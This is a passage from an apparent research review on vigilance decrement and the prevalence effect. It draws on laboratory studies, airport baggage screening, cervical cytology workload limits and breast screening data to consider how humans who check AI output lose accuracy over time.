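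The evidence that control weakens is thin. Hemmerich and colleagues report one study in which executive control didn't decline with time on task. In another, people whose control declined more tended to have a larger fall in detection, but the correlation was fairly small. In the theory, control weakens because people adopt less effortful ways of working when targets are so unlikely. Hemmerich and colleagues find this explanation rather abstract.

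A fuller explanation is the opportunity-cost model, in which people keep comparing the value of staying on a task with the value of doing something else, often without being aware of it. After half an hour without finding an error, someone checking AI answers sees less value in continuing, and an unread message on her phone becomes more tempting. She could still read each answer closely, but she puts in less effort.

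This model predicts that better incentives will reduce the decline. Esterman and Rothlein's group tested this by promising people a reward that they might still earn right up to the end of the task. The decline disappeared, and people had fewer lapses overall. Hemmerich and colleagues cite another study in which rewards during the vigil improved performance only briefly. The results may differ because a reward that people can still earn until the end gives them a reason to keep trying.

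The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further and argues that the decrement arises because someone else makes people keep watch. He regards it as largely a product of laboratory design. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that performance also declines in realistic driving and military surveillance tasks. They accept that motivation may matter and cite evidence that people do better when they control the pace. Most people who check AI output can decide when to open the next answer, which people in laboratory studies usually can't.

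If a reward can restore performance, the capacity needed for it can't have been completely used up. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a proposal that could reconcile depletion with this effect. In this proposal, active brain cells use up the available glucose but can draw on a reserve of glycogen (stored sugar) in neighbouring cells, which people use only when the task seems worth it. But nobody has shown that glucose or glycogen causes the decrement. The reserve also makes the theory harder to refute, because both a decline and a recovery fit it.

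### Falling expectation of targets

People may also adopt the stricter criterion because they learn during a vigil how rare targets are. If they expected too many at first, perhaps because the practice session had many, they should come to miss more targets, raise fewer false alarms and answer "no signal" faster.

In *Exploring Mechanisms Underlying Time-on-Task Effects in Decision-Making Tasks*, Carson, Menke and colleagues (2025) had participants do two vigilance tasks with a complex decision task in between. In both vigilance tasks, participants caught fewer targets over time, but they also responded faster and correctly dismissed more non-targets. Tired people would normally be expected to slow down, so Carson and colleagues attribute the results to a mixture of fatigue, strategic learning and changes in memory.

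Falling expectation is a good explanation for the stricter criterion that most vigilance researchers find. But it can't explain why half an hour's rest restored detection in Mackworth's experiment, because people don't forget in half an hour that double jumps are rare. It also doesn't easily explain lapses, in which a person isn't reading, rather than reading attentively but expecting no errors.

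If falling expectation were the only cause, someone who had done the job for months wouldn't get worse during a session, because she would already know roughly how often the AI model gets things wrong. She might instead apply a strict standard for flagging errors from the start and miss the same share of them all day.

### Models of lapses and reduced effort

These theories are hard to compare partly because theorists describe them in words. Depletion theorists rarely specify how much capacity a task uses or how quickly that capacity recovers. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls depletion theory "qualitative and vague" for this reason. Researchers who build a computational model have to specify what changes and by how much, so they can check the model's output against people's responses.

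In *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task*, people judged the position of a mark on a screen. In the model, attentive people compared the mark with two cut-offs, one on each side of the midpoint, while inattentive people guessed. Sensitivity, criterion, lapses and guessing could all change over time. The best explanation for the falling detection rate was that people became stricter, lapsed more often and changed how they guessed. This fits the evidence from psychometric curves, but it doesn't explain why people lapse. They could be depleted, bored or saving effort.

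A different kind of model starts from microlapses, brief interruptions in effortful thinking. In *Modeling Short-term Fatigue Decrements in the Successive/Simultaneous Discrimination Task*, Curley and Morris extended such a model from a simple reaction task to vigilance tasks with different memory demands. On this account, a lapse of the same length does more harm in some tasks than in others. A checker whose mind goes blank for a second can look again if the policy is open beside the answer, but she may lose track of the policy if she was holding it in memory.

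*Examining the Role of Task Requirements in the Magnitude of the Vigilance Decrement* (Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea by tracking people's eyes during tasks with and without a memory demand. People became slower over time in both tasks, mainly in the later stages of taking in the display and responding. Because the delays were similar, the researchers suggested that the same process caused them in both tasks, and that its effect on detection depended on what the task required. Memory load could then steepen the decline in detection without using up any resource faster.

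### Do short breaks help?

Ariga and Lleras (2011) started from the observation that an unchanging image can disappear from awareness. They suspected that the goal of a task might also fade from the mind when it stays active for too long, which they called goal habituation. They proposed that, if so, a short interruption might be enough to bring the goal back.

*Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* describes an experiment in which people remembered some digits while doing a visual vigilance task. Those who reported the digits only at the end got much worse at the main task over time. Another group switched to the digits twice during the session, and their performance didn't decline. The experiment had 84 participants in four groups and lasted about an hour, according to the University of Illinois's *Give Me a Break* (2011). In a press release from the same university, Alejandro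 Lleras, who co-wrote the paper, recommended brief breaks during long tasks such as studying or doing one's taxes.

The result challenged depletion theory, because the group that did well had no extra rest and did an additional task, which should have used up more capacity. But the groups were small, with about 21 people each if they were equal in size.

Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, tested the idea on 498 people. During a visual vigil, some switched briefly to another task, and others saw cues that were unrelated to the task but might have jolted them out of a mindless state. Neither helped, and all the groups lost sensitivity and slowed down to about the same extent. They also reported similar workloads and amounts of mind wandering. A Bayesian analysis, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, favoured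 no effect. This counts against both goal habituation and the simplest form of mindlessness theory.

*Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) compared rest with several other activities. Students watched ovals flash on a screen 50 times a minute and pressed a key for the 18% that appeared slightly further out than usual. After two blocks, one group rested for about 1.8 minutes, while others switched to a different task or carried on. Everyone then did a final block. In the first experiment, with 266 students, sensitivity rose slightly after the rest. It fell by about the same amount in students who continued and in those who switched to watching for a particular letter.

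The second experiment had 521 students, longer blocks and two more groups, who did short memory tasks during the interruption. The table compares performance just before and just after the interruption.

| Activity during the interruption | Students | Sensitivity (A′) before | Sensitivity (A′) after | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 130 | 0.860 | 0.913 | 12 ms faster |
| Memory for letters | 96 | 0.859 | 0.882 | 4 ms slower |
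| Watching for a letter | 95 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 25 ms slower |
| Memory for locations | 91 | 0.863 | 0.853 | 18 ms slower |
| Continuing with the ovals | 109 | 0.874 | 0.831 | 41 ms slower |

Helton and Russell had predicted that rest would be best, followed by memory for letters, which has least in common with watching for ovals. Memory for locations and watching for a letter would come next, in either order, and continuing to watch for ovals would be worst. The results matched this prediction on both measures. Five activities can be ranked in 120 orders, and the prediction allowed two of them, so Helton and Russell calculated a 1.7% probability that it would be right by chance.

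That overstates how surprising the result is. Researchers had known since Mackworth that rest helps, so almost anyone would have expected rest to come first and continuing the task to come last. The other three activities can then come in six orders, and the prediction allowed two of them, so the distinctive part of the prediction had a one-in-three chance of being right.

The comparison between rest and the memory tasks is stronger evidence against boredom theories. If boredom caused the decline, a memory game with constantly changing items should have refreshed people more than watching a countdown, but the countdown helped more. Supporters of boredom theories could reply, as Helton and Russell acknowledge, that people enjoyed daydreaming during the rest, but this wouldn't explain why some memory tasks helped more than others.

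Rest also seems to work better when people know how long it will last. Helton and Russell showed participants how much of their break was left about every 20 seconds. They point out that a break with no known end can become a vigilance task, because people have to keep watching for the task to resume.

The second experiment lasted only about seven minutes, with an item every 1.2 seconds, so it can't be used to work out how long a break someone needs after an hour of reading. It does suggest that moving a checker from one set of AI answers to another for a few minutes is a poor substitute for letting her stop. But the evidence on switching is inconsistent. In the first experiment, switching to the letter task was no better for sensitivity than continuing, while in the second, students who switched to it maintained their sensitivity.

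### Differences between people

A group's average can decline smoothly even if few of its members do. Hemmerich and colleagues point out that the usual curve, a steep early loss followed by a plateau, rarely fits individuals well. One checker might lose concentration after five minutes and recover, while another holds steady for twenty and then gets worse. A fixed rule based on the average will suit neither exactly.

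Age is one source of these differences. Unexpectedly, older adults slowed less than students during a 30-minute reaction task in *A multimodal analysis of sustained attention in younger and older adults* (Robison, Diede and colleagues, 2022), which compared 60 students with 62 older adults. A row of zeros appeared on the screen and, after 2 to 10 seconds, began counting up like a stopwatch. Participants pressed a key as soon as they noticed. The students slowed by about 60 milliseconds from the first fifth of the task to the last. The older adults slowed by about 12 milliseconds, which wasn't clearly different from no change.

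The older adults also reported less mind wandering, more motivation and less drowsiness, but they rated the task as more demanding. These results fit poorly with a simple depletion theory. If older people have less spare mental capacity, as several theories of ageing assume, and a task demands more of them, they should tire faster.

The older adults may instead have slowed less because they were more willing to make an effort. They had signed up to a database of research volunteers and received ten dollars an hour, while the students took part for course credit. But the age groups still differed in how much they slowed when Robison and colleagues took motivation, drowsiness and perceived demand into account. Either people's ratings didn't capture the relevant kind of motivation, or something else protected the older group.

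Reacting to a stopwatch also doesn't require people to judge whether something is wrong. Robison and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which people had to tell targets from non-targets. In two, older adults performed worse overall than younger ones but declined no more steeply, and in a third they performed better overall and declined less. Employers therefore have no good reason to assume that older checkers' performance will decline sooner, but they can't infer from the reaction task that older checkers will catch more errors.

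### Which explanations survive

Boredom alone can't explain why a memory load usually steepens the decline, or why watching a countdown refreshed people more than playing a memory game did. The experiment with 498 people left little support for goal habituation.

Depletion explains the results on memory load and rest, but it explains the results on incentives less well. Mackworth's telephone call to his watchers restored detection for a while, though a call doesn't replenish anything. The promise of a reward prevented the decline altogether. Depletion can explain these results only if people normally hold some of their capacity in reserve, and in that case the decision to hold it back explains much of the decline.

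The best-supported view is that people learn that targets are rare and become stricter about what they report as a target, and that they also gradually give less attention to a task that offers little in return. This loss of attention harms detection more when the load is heavier. Resource-control theory and the opportunity-cost model both describe something like this, but they are flexible enough to fit most results after the fact, and researchers have tested them less than the depletion theory.

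Offering a reward halfway through two vigils, one with a light memory load and one with a heavy load, could help show whether detection falls because people hold back effort or because the task depletes their mental resources. If people had only been holding back effort, the reward should restore detection in both vigils. If the heavy load had depleted their resources, detection should recover less in that vigil, however much people wanted the money.

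## Airport X-ray images and cervical smears: rare targets under legal limits

European law limits how long an airport screener may look at X-ray images without a break or a change of task. United States law limits how many cervical smears one person may examine in a day. Both jobs are closer to checking AI output than Mackworth's clock test was, because each item stays in view until the checker decides. Targets are very rare in both jobs, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones, however long they have been working.

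### The prevalence effect

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed people displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background and asked whether each display contained a tool. When half of the displays contained one, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, and they decided much faster that a display had no tool. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect. Wolfe's group repeated the experiment in 2007 with X-ray images of baggage, and people missed 46% of the targets when targets were rare. Other researchers have since found the effect in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and cancers, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

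People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see. Still, a checker who often finds wrong figures in AI answers could stay alert to those and miss the occasional invented rule.

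Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* counts officers of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) among the people who show it. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes an experiment in which 71 professional screeners took an hour-long test twice, several weeks apart. Half of the bags in one version contained a gun, knife or bomb, compared with an eighth in the other. Screeners caught a larger share of the threats when threats were common, but also raised more false alarms.

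### Is it sensitivity or the criterion?

A fall in both hits and false alarms suggests a stricter criterion, and for someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, becoming stricter is the right response to rare targets. Suppose that misses and false alarms count equally. The best criterion is then

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the prevalence and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from flagging an item only when it is more likely to be a target than not, given how suspicious it looks. At a prevalence of 50%, c is 0. For a checker with a d′ of 2.5 and a prevalence of 1%, it is 1.84.

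If she reads 1,000 AI answers, 10 of them faulty, and applies that criterion, she will flag about three of the faulty answers and one sound one, making about eight mistakes in total. With c at 0, she would catch about nine of the faulty answers but also flag about 105 sound ones. The strict criterion gives far fewer mistakes in total but far more misses, so it is no longer the best choice if a miss does more harm than a false alarm. If a miss were 99 times as bad, the best criterion would be 0 again.

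Buser's screeners had a higher d′ when threats were rare, which makes it harder to tell whether sensitivity had changed as well. People are unlikely to get both faster and better at recognising threats when there are fewer of them, so d′ is probably the wrong measure for this task. It assumes that harmless items vary as much as threats in how suspicious they look, but threats in baggage seem to vary more. For example, a pistol may be obvious, while a dismantled bomb may look like electronics.

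A measure called d<sub>a</sub> allows for this:

d<sub>a</sub> = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates, and s is the spread of the harmless curve divided by the spread of the target curve. When s is 1, the formula gives d′. Suppose s is 0.6. A screener has 84% hits and 10% false alarms when threats are common, and 70% hits and 2% false alarms when they are rare. Her d′ appears to rise from 2.28 to 2.58, but her d<sub>a</sub> is about 2.1 both times because only her criterion has moved.

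Buser's experiment gave an s of 0.65, close to the values in earlier studies of X-ray images. But Buser estimated s by comparing the same screeners at the two prevalences, which assumes that only the criterion changed. The experiment therefore supports the criterion explanation but does not prove it.

A stricter criterion is also only part of the explanation. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer of the objects in an image when targets are rare. Someone who stops searching early can miss a gun she never looked at. Like a stricter criterion, stopping early lowers both hits and false alarms, so the two rates alone can't distinguish them. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, in some circumstances people also get into the habit of answering "no" and respond before they have finished judging the image.

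The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven remedies, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people after each trial whether they were right, but this also raised false alarms.

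### Fictional weapons in real bags

Airports try to counteract the rarity of real threats with threat image projection. Software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the images of about 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. If the screener marks the threat, she sees a message that it was fictional, and if she doesn't, she sees a message that she missed it. This makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback and lets the airport measure each screener's hit rate, which it could not do with real threats.

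A prevalence of 1% to 4% is still low, and Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed 30% of targets at 1%. According to its title, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did no better than having a second person check every image. That study simulated breast screening, but its result is a reason not to assume that fictional threats solve the problem.

Projected threat images do seem to measure how well screeners detect real threats. Buser compared four years of projected threats at one European airport with 1,194 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the projected threats were also more likely to catch the real items. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (about 80%) than of the projected ones, so an airport that relied on the projected images would overestimate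 its security. Buser also cites a study in which about a third of projected images looked unrealistic, which may allow screeners to spot the editing rather than the weapon.

A screener's hit rate is mostly luck when it is based on only a few projected threats. Buser measured reliability by randomly splitting each screener's results in half and checking how well one half predicted the other. With about 100 projected threats per screener, reliability was 0.7, which is enough to group screeners roughly but too low for decisions with consequences for them, such as compulsory retraining. At this airport, 2.9% of images contained a projected threat, so a screener had to look at roughly 3,400 bags to see 100 projected threats.

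The number needed also rose over the four years, from 92 to 205, probably because screeners had improved and their scores had bunched together near the top. Buser recommends replacing some of the images regularly, for example 10% a year, so that screeners don't learn them. An employer who plants known errors among AI answers would likewise need many of them per checker and would have to keep writing new ones.

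### The 20-minute rule

Point 4.1.2.11 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) says that people screening cabin baggage "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must then stop reviewing images for at least 10 minutes. For hold baggage, the same limits apply only while images arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

Screeners do not have to rest during the ten minutes, and often move to another position where they search bags by hand or help passengers unload their belongings. In the laboratory, however, rest restored detection better than a change of task did.

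The limit doesn't come from research on baggage. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, cite an airport security expert who believed that it came from vigilance research. TSA officers work at the X-ray machine for 30 minutes at a time. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, could not establish where that figure came from.

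Speed and colleagues doubt that the laboratory vigil is a good model for this work. In the experiments that See and colleagues reviewed, signals lasted at most 1.5 seconds, so a person who looked away could miss one. An officer at an X-ray machine can stop the belt, look again or ask a colleague. Results from other kinds of inspection are mixed. People looking for noxious weeds from the air got worse over several hours, while people inspecting for defects with an electrical probe at their own pace showed no decline over four hours. According to a 1985 review that Speed and colleagues cite, inspectors often inspect for only 5 to 15 minutes before another part of the job interrupts them. Someone checking a constant queue of AI answers may have fewer such interruptions.

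### Screening for up to an hour

The laboratory experiment with 71 screeners also tested the 20-minute rule. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of images, and the other worked for an hour without stopping. *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, the article on this experiment, reports that performance did not decline in either group. Breaks made no difference to accuracy, but the screeners who took them reported less distress.

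The criterion did change between the first 20 minutes and the second, then stayed level. Screeners became stricter when an eighth of the bags contained a threat and more lenient when half did. Tiredness alone can't easily explain changes in opposite directions, but learning can. The screeners knew the prevalence from their instructions but adjusted only as they experienced it. This supports the view that people become stricter during a vigil because they discover how rare targets are, which helps to explain the usual decrement. It also suggests that telling someone who checks AI output the error rate won't be enough to set their criterion.

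An eighth is far more than the share of real bags with a threat in them, and a miss in a laboratory harms nobody, so researchers have also used projected threats to study screeners at work. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed sessions of up to 30 minutes at an airport. The hit rate stayed steady when screeners handled few images. When they handled more than 5.4 a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, according to Buser and colleagues. Misses therefore more than doubled, from 6% to 13%, and most of the increase came after the European limit. (Buser's thesis gives the fall as only 2 percentage points, which matches the figure for the first 20 minutes.)

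Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month trial at an international airport. They randomly assigned screeners, who worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, to either the usual 20-minute sessions or sessions of up to an hour. They analysed the 41 screeners who completed at least eight sessions. Those in the long-session group could stop early if they felt tired. Their hit rate stayed about the same over time when the load was low or average and fell when it was high. Overall, they caught 85.5% of projected threats, and the 20-minute group caught 85.7%.

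This is weaker evidence for hour-long sessions than it seems. Sessions in the long group lasted 35 minutes on average, partly because other duties interrupted them. Screeners could also leave when they felt their concentration slipping, so the data from the last 20 minutes come disproportionately from people who felt able to continue. Screeners said screening became difficult after about 39 minutes on average and that about 32 minutes was ideal. Buser and colleagues recommend considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes, but only after other airports have repeated the trial.

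The largest of these studies, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), analysed 642,035 decisions on projected threats by 1,482 screeners, who worked for about 20 minutes at a time. Even within the legal limit, the hit rate fell slightly as sessions went on, and it fell faster when the load was high.

The table compares the size of these effects, using the published coefficients of the two models. "Early" and "late" mean one standard deviation before and after the average minute, and a high load is one standard deviation above the average. The trial had longer sessions, so "late" refers to a later minute there.

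| | Hit rate early in the session | Hit rate late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Buser and colleagues, average load | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Buser and colleagues, high load | 86.9% | 81.4% |
| Latscha and colleagues, average load | 87.2% | 86.6% |
| Latscha and colleagues, high load | 87.1% | 86.3% |

The trial's analysis included only 6,332 projected threats, so the fall in detection at average load could be due to chance. Latscha and colleagues had a hundred times as many, and could detect a fall of well under one percentage point. So the two studies agree more than their summaries suggest. At average load, detection probably declines, but too little to matter much within 20 minutes.

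Differences between screeners were far larger than the decline over time. By the same calculation, a screener one standard deviation above the average in Latscha and colleagues' data caught about 92% of projected threats, and one equally far below it caught about 80%. Where screeners worked also mattered more than how many minutes they had been screening. They caught 1.14 percentage points more in a quiet room than at the noisy checkpoint, although their hit rate declined just as fast in the quiet room.

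### Why a high load steepens the decline

In the trial, screeners got faster as sessions went on and sent fewer bags for a manual search. In the larger study, screeners gave up sooner on the images in which they missed a threat, but took about as long as before to find the threats they caught. Both research teams explain this with a theory by Rubinstein, in which people save mental effort by searching less thoroughly, particularly when there is a lot to do. The theory resembles the opportunity-cost model, in which people also withhold effort. Rubinstein's theory fits the results better than boredom, which should have hurt performance most when there was little to look at, and better than simple depletion, which should have made people slower.

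But neither study could measure false alarms. The systems recorded how many bags screeners rejected or how they responded to projected threats, but not which rejected bags were harmless. We therefore can't tell from the field data whether screeners became stricter about what they counted as a threat or less able to recognise one.

Both teams also calculated load from the number of images a screener checked, which rises when the queue is long but also when the screener hurries. Some "high load" sessions may have been ones in which the screener was rushing, and she might have missed more threats for that reason. To isolate the effect of load, an airport would have to vary the flow of bags at random.

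The trial also offers a limited test of whether checking gets worse later in the day. Buser and colleagues divided the period from 4 a.m. to 8 p.m. into two-hour blocks and found no clear difference in hit rate between any block and the one around midday. This doesn't rule out an evening decline, because the evening estimates were very imprecise and screeners on different shifts would have worked for different lengths of time by then.

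*Time on Task Effects during Interactive Visual Search* reports that airports are replacing flat X-ray images with three-dimensional scans that screeners can rotate and enlarge. Screeners may spend longer on each bag as a result, and the figures for images per minute may not apply to these scans.

### A hundred slides a day

For a cervical smear, or Pap test, a laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist searches a slide of cells under a microscope for signs of cancer or its early stages. Typically, fewer than 1% of screening cases contain these signs. Under the United States regulation 42 CFR 493.1274, one person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, even if she works at several laboratories. This is an absolute maximum, and laboratories must not use it as a performance target.

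Her own limit may be lower, because a technical supervisor sets a maximum for each person based on that person's performance and reassesses it every six months (Gagnon, 2012, *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*). Under federal guidance, one general limit for the whole laboratory isn't enough.

The limit of 100 slides applies to an eight-hour day and shrinks in proportion for shorter ones, so it depends on which hours count. In its proposed state standards, Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, counts only hours spent examining slides, not breaks or other duties. CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists, gives the example of a four-hour shift with two 15-minute breaks, which contains 3.5 hours of screening. At 100 slides per eight hours, that allows 43 slides, whereas counting the breaks would allow 50. Roberson (2012) asked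 for more accurate records of screening time and noted that the federal limit predates automated screening.

Some specialists consider 100 slides too many. Recommendations in CAP Today call for an average of no more than 70 a day, which would raise the time for each slide from 4.8 minutes to 6.9. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, thought almost any lower limit would be an improvement but that changing the number alone would not be enough.

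Dividing eight hours by 100 gives the time available for each slide, but not how accuracy changes with volume. To measure that, a laboratory would have to give the same people different quotas on different days and have someone else re-examine their slides. Comparing people who chose to work fast with people who chose to work slowly could hide the effect, because the two groups may differ in skill.

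### Slides that a machine has already sorted

Laboratories also use systems that scan each slide and select the fields of view most likely to contain abnormal cells. The cytotechnologist looks at those fields. If they seem normal, she can report the slide as negative without examining the rest. If she sees an abnormality, she has to review the whole slide.

CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains how slides count toward a screener's legal limit. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the fields a machine has selected, and as one and a half if she then does a full review. A full review without machine selection counts as one.

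Faison (2012), in a presentation to the federal advisory committee on clinical laboratories, showed why such a rule is necessary. A clinical study of the ThinPrep Imaging System had led to a limit of 200 slides a day, and 22% of the slides in the study needed a full review. At 100 slides in eight hours, a full review takes 4.8 minutes, so the 44 slides in 200 that need one take about 211 minutes. That leaves about 269 minutes of the eight hours for checking the selected fields on all 200 slides, or about 1.35 minutes per slide. A slide that needs both steps therefore takes about 6.15 minutes.

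The 200 slides fit into eight hours only if the share needing a full review is 22% or less. Faison gave the example of a laboratory where it is 50%. The table uses the same times to show how the length of the working day changes, and how many slides a person may examine if the weighted total must stay within 100.

| Share of slides needing a full review | Time for 200 slides | Slides allowed under the weighted limit |
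|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 hours | 200 |
| 22% | 8 hours | 138 |
| 50% | 12.5 hours | 100 |

A similar error is easy to make with AI output. Suppose software highlights the doubtful sentences in each AI answer, and the checker reads the whole answer and its source only if a highlighted sentence looks wrong. Her employer times the work during a month when the AI makes few mistakes, and doubles her quota. If the AI then makes more mistakes, she will have to do more full checks, and the quota will be impossible to meet when careful checking matters most.

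She can still meet it by finding fewer abnormalities. A cytotechnologist who decides that the selected fields look normal saves 4.8 minutes on that slide, so one who is behind schedule has a reason to judge doubtful cells normal. The extra work that follows a "yes" acts like a penalty, and such penalties tend to make people require stronger evidence before saying "yes".

Machine selection also creates misses that closer attention to the selected material cannot prevent. If the abnormal cells lie outside the selected fields and those fields look normal, the cytotechnologist never sees the abnormal cells. In baggage screening, an incorrect selection can draw attention away from a visible threat. In an experiment with 115 professional screeners, software marked suspected explosives on the images, and screeners missed more knives when it had marked a different part of the bag than when it had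 marked nothing.

### Minutes or volume

The European rule limits screening sessions to 20 minutes but does not limit the pace of work. In Buser and colleagues' trial, the long-session group checked about seven images a minute. At that rate, a screener can see about 140 bags within the rule's 20 minutes, more than the number of slides a cytotechnologist may examine in a day. Yet in the airport studies, a fast pace was associated with the steepest decline.

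A limit on daily volume caps the average pace but doesn't require breaks. A cytotechnologist could examine slides for four hours without a break and stay within the federal limit. She could also work slowly all morning and rush through the rest in the afternoon.

Someone who reads one or two AI answers a minute works well below the pace at which airport screeners' hit rates clearly declined. On this evidence, stopping her every 20 minutes would do little for her accuracy, though it might make the work less unpleasant. A daily cap on answers, weighted by how many need a full check, would better protect her from having to rush, but only if her manager didn't turn the maximum into a quota, which the American rule explicitly forbids.

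The American practice of setting individual limits also fits the airport evidence better than a uniform rule, because screeners differed from one another far more than they changed during a session. But to set them, a supervisor needs to know how much each person misses, and measuring that takes many known targets per person.

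## Medical images read in batches and on long shifts

The airport studies relied on fictional threats and could not count false alarms. English breast screening avoids both problems because the programme records every decision its readers make and, later, which women had cancer. These records are the strongest field evidence that checking does not simply get worse with time on task. However, studies of radiologists on long shifts suggest that errors increase after many hours.

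### Two readers and few cancers

In England, the health service invites women for a breast X-ray, or mammogram, every three years. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) describes the process. Two specialists examine each woman's mammograms separately, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group usually decides. At the time, the programme recalled about 40 of every 1,000 women and found cancer in about 8 of them. About 3 more in every 1,000 developed symptoms of cancer before their next screening, because a tumour had grown since the last one or the readers had missed it.

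Readers usually work through a batch of 30 to 50 women without a break. At these rates, most batches contain no cancer at all.

Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) examined four years of records from seven readers at one centre, covering more than 170,000 cases, in an early study called *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*. Readers recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than in the next ten. The recall rate was "2.3% higher", which could mean 2.3 percentage points or 2.3% of the rate itself. Rest might have made the readers better at spotting cancer, or they might just have been more willing to recall women. The sample was too small to show whether they found more cancers in the first ten cases.

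### Reversing the second reader's order

If readers lose vigilance during a batch, two people who read it in the same order will both be least attentive for the last few women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether having one reader start from the other end would help. Software randomly assigned each batch to the same order for both readers or to opposite orders. In some same-order batches both readers went backwards, so a reader going backwards couldn't tell which group the batch was in. The trial involved 46 centres, 360 readers, 37,688 batches and 1,194,147 women.

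Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The programme found cancer in 0.88% of women whose readers used opposite orders and 0.87% of those whose readers used the same order. The researchers designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or about 300 in the opposite-order group. The programme found 60 more in that group than in the other, with a 95% confidence interval from about 120 fewer to 240 more.

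Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, took this result to indicate that there was no vigilance decrement. But comparing the groups could hardly have revealed one. Suppose each reader misses 10% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 20% in the second, that their misses are independent, and that one reader's suspicion is enough for the programme to find the cancer. If they read the batch in the same order, both miss 1% of the early cancers and 4% of the late ones, or 2.5% on average. If they read it in opposite orders, both miss 2%. So even if the miss rate doubled late in a batch, reversing the order for one reader would find only another 0.5% of cancers, or about 30 in a trial of this size.

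The recall figures also show that the comparison could reveal little. Individual readers recalled 6.4% of women at the first position in a batch and 4.6% at the fortieth, but reversing the order changed neither the overall recall rate nor how often the readers disagreed.

The trial's better evidence comes from following individual readers through a batch. After adjustment for the women's age and previous screening, the odds that the first reader found a cancer were almost the same at the fortieth case as at the first (odds ratio 0.995, 95% confidence interval 0.938 to 1.055). A loss of more than about 6% over 40 cases is therefore unlikely. Forty cases take 20 to 30 minutes, and Mackworth's watchers lost about 10% after their first half-hour.

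### Two hundred cases in a session

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's data to follow readers over longer stretches of reading. They joined consecutive batches into one session unless the reader had gone 20 minutes without entering a decision. They also had records of cancers that women developed within three years of screening, so they could count misses. The analysis covered 360 experts and 1,069,566 women, of whom 8,761 had a cancer that screening found and 2,046 had one that appeared later.

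Readers recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session, 3.99% at the fortieth case, 3.69% at the hundredth and 3.24% at the two-hundredth. They also got faster. The average time for each woman's mammograms fell from 73.7 seconds to 55.1. The share of cancers they detected did not change significantly. (Medical researchers call this share "sensitivity", but it is the hit rate, not d′.)

The researchers concluded that accuracy improves with time on task. They calculated that in a programme screening two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates would be 28,400 unnecessary recalls. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because these are one reader's decisions and the programme doesn't act on all of them. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, which also uses English data, first readers recalled 3.90%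 of women who had been screened before, but only 3.01% were recalled after arbitration.

The lack of a significant change in the hit rate also doesn't show that the rate stayed constant. For every five further cases, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases this factor applies forty times, lowering the odds by about 8%, with an interval from a 21% drop to a 3% rise. The data are compatible with no decline, but also with a loss that would matter to patients. They are stronger evidence against a large early decline than against a small, slow one.

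The analysis was observational, so the researchers checked whether something other than time on task could explain the changes. Radiographers might have seen different kinds of women early and late in the day, for example. In half of the trial, the two readers viewed the images in opposite orders, so the women one reader saw first were those the other saw last. Recall rates and reading times still fell for both readers. Both also fell when the researchers compared only sessions above a given length, so the pattern didn't arise from mixing slow readers who took short sessions with fast readers who took long ones.

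### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

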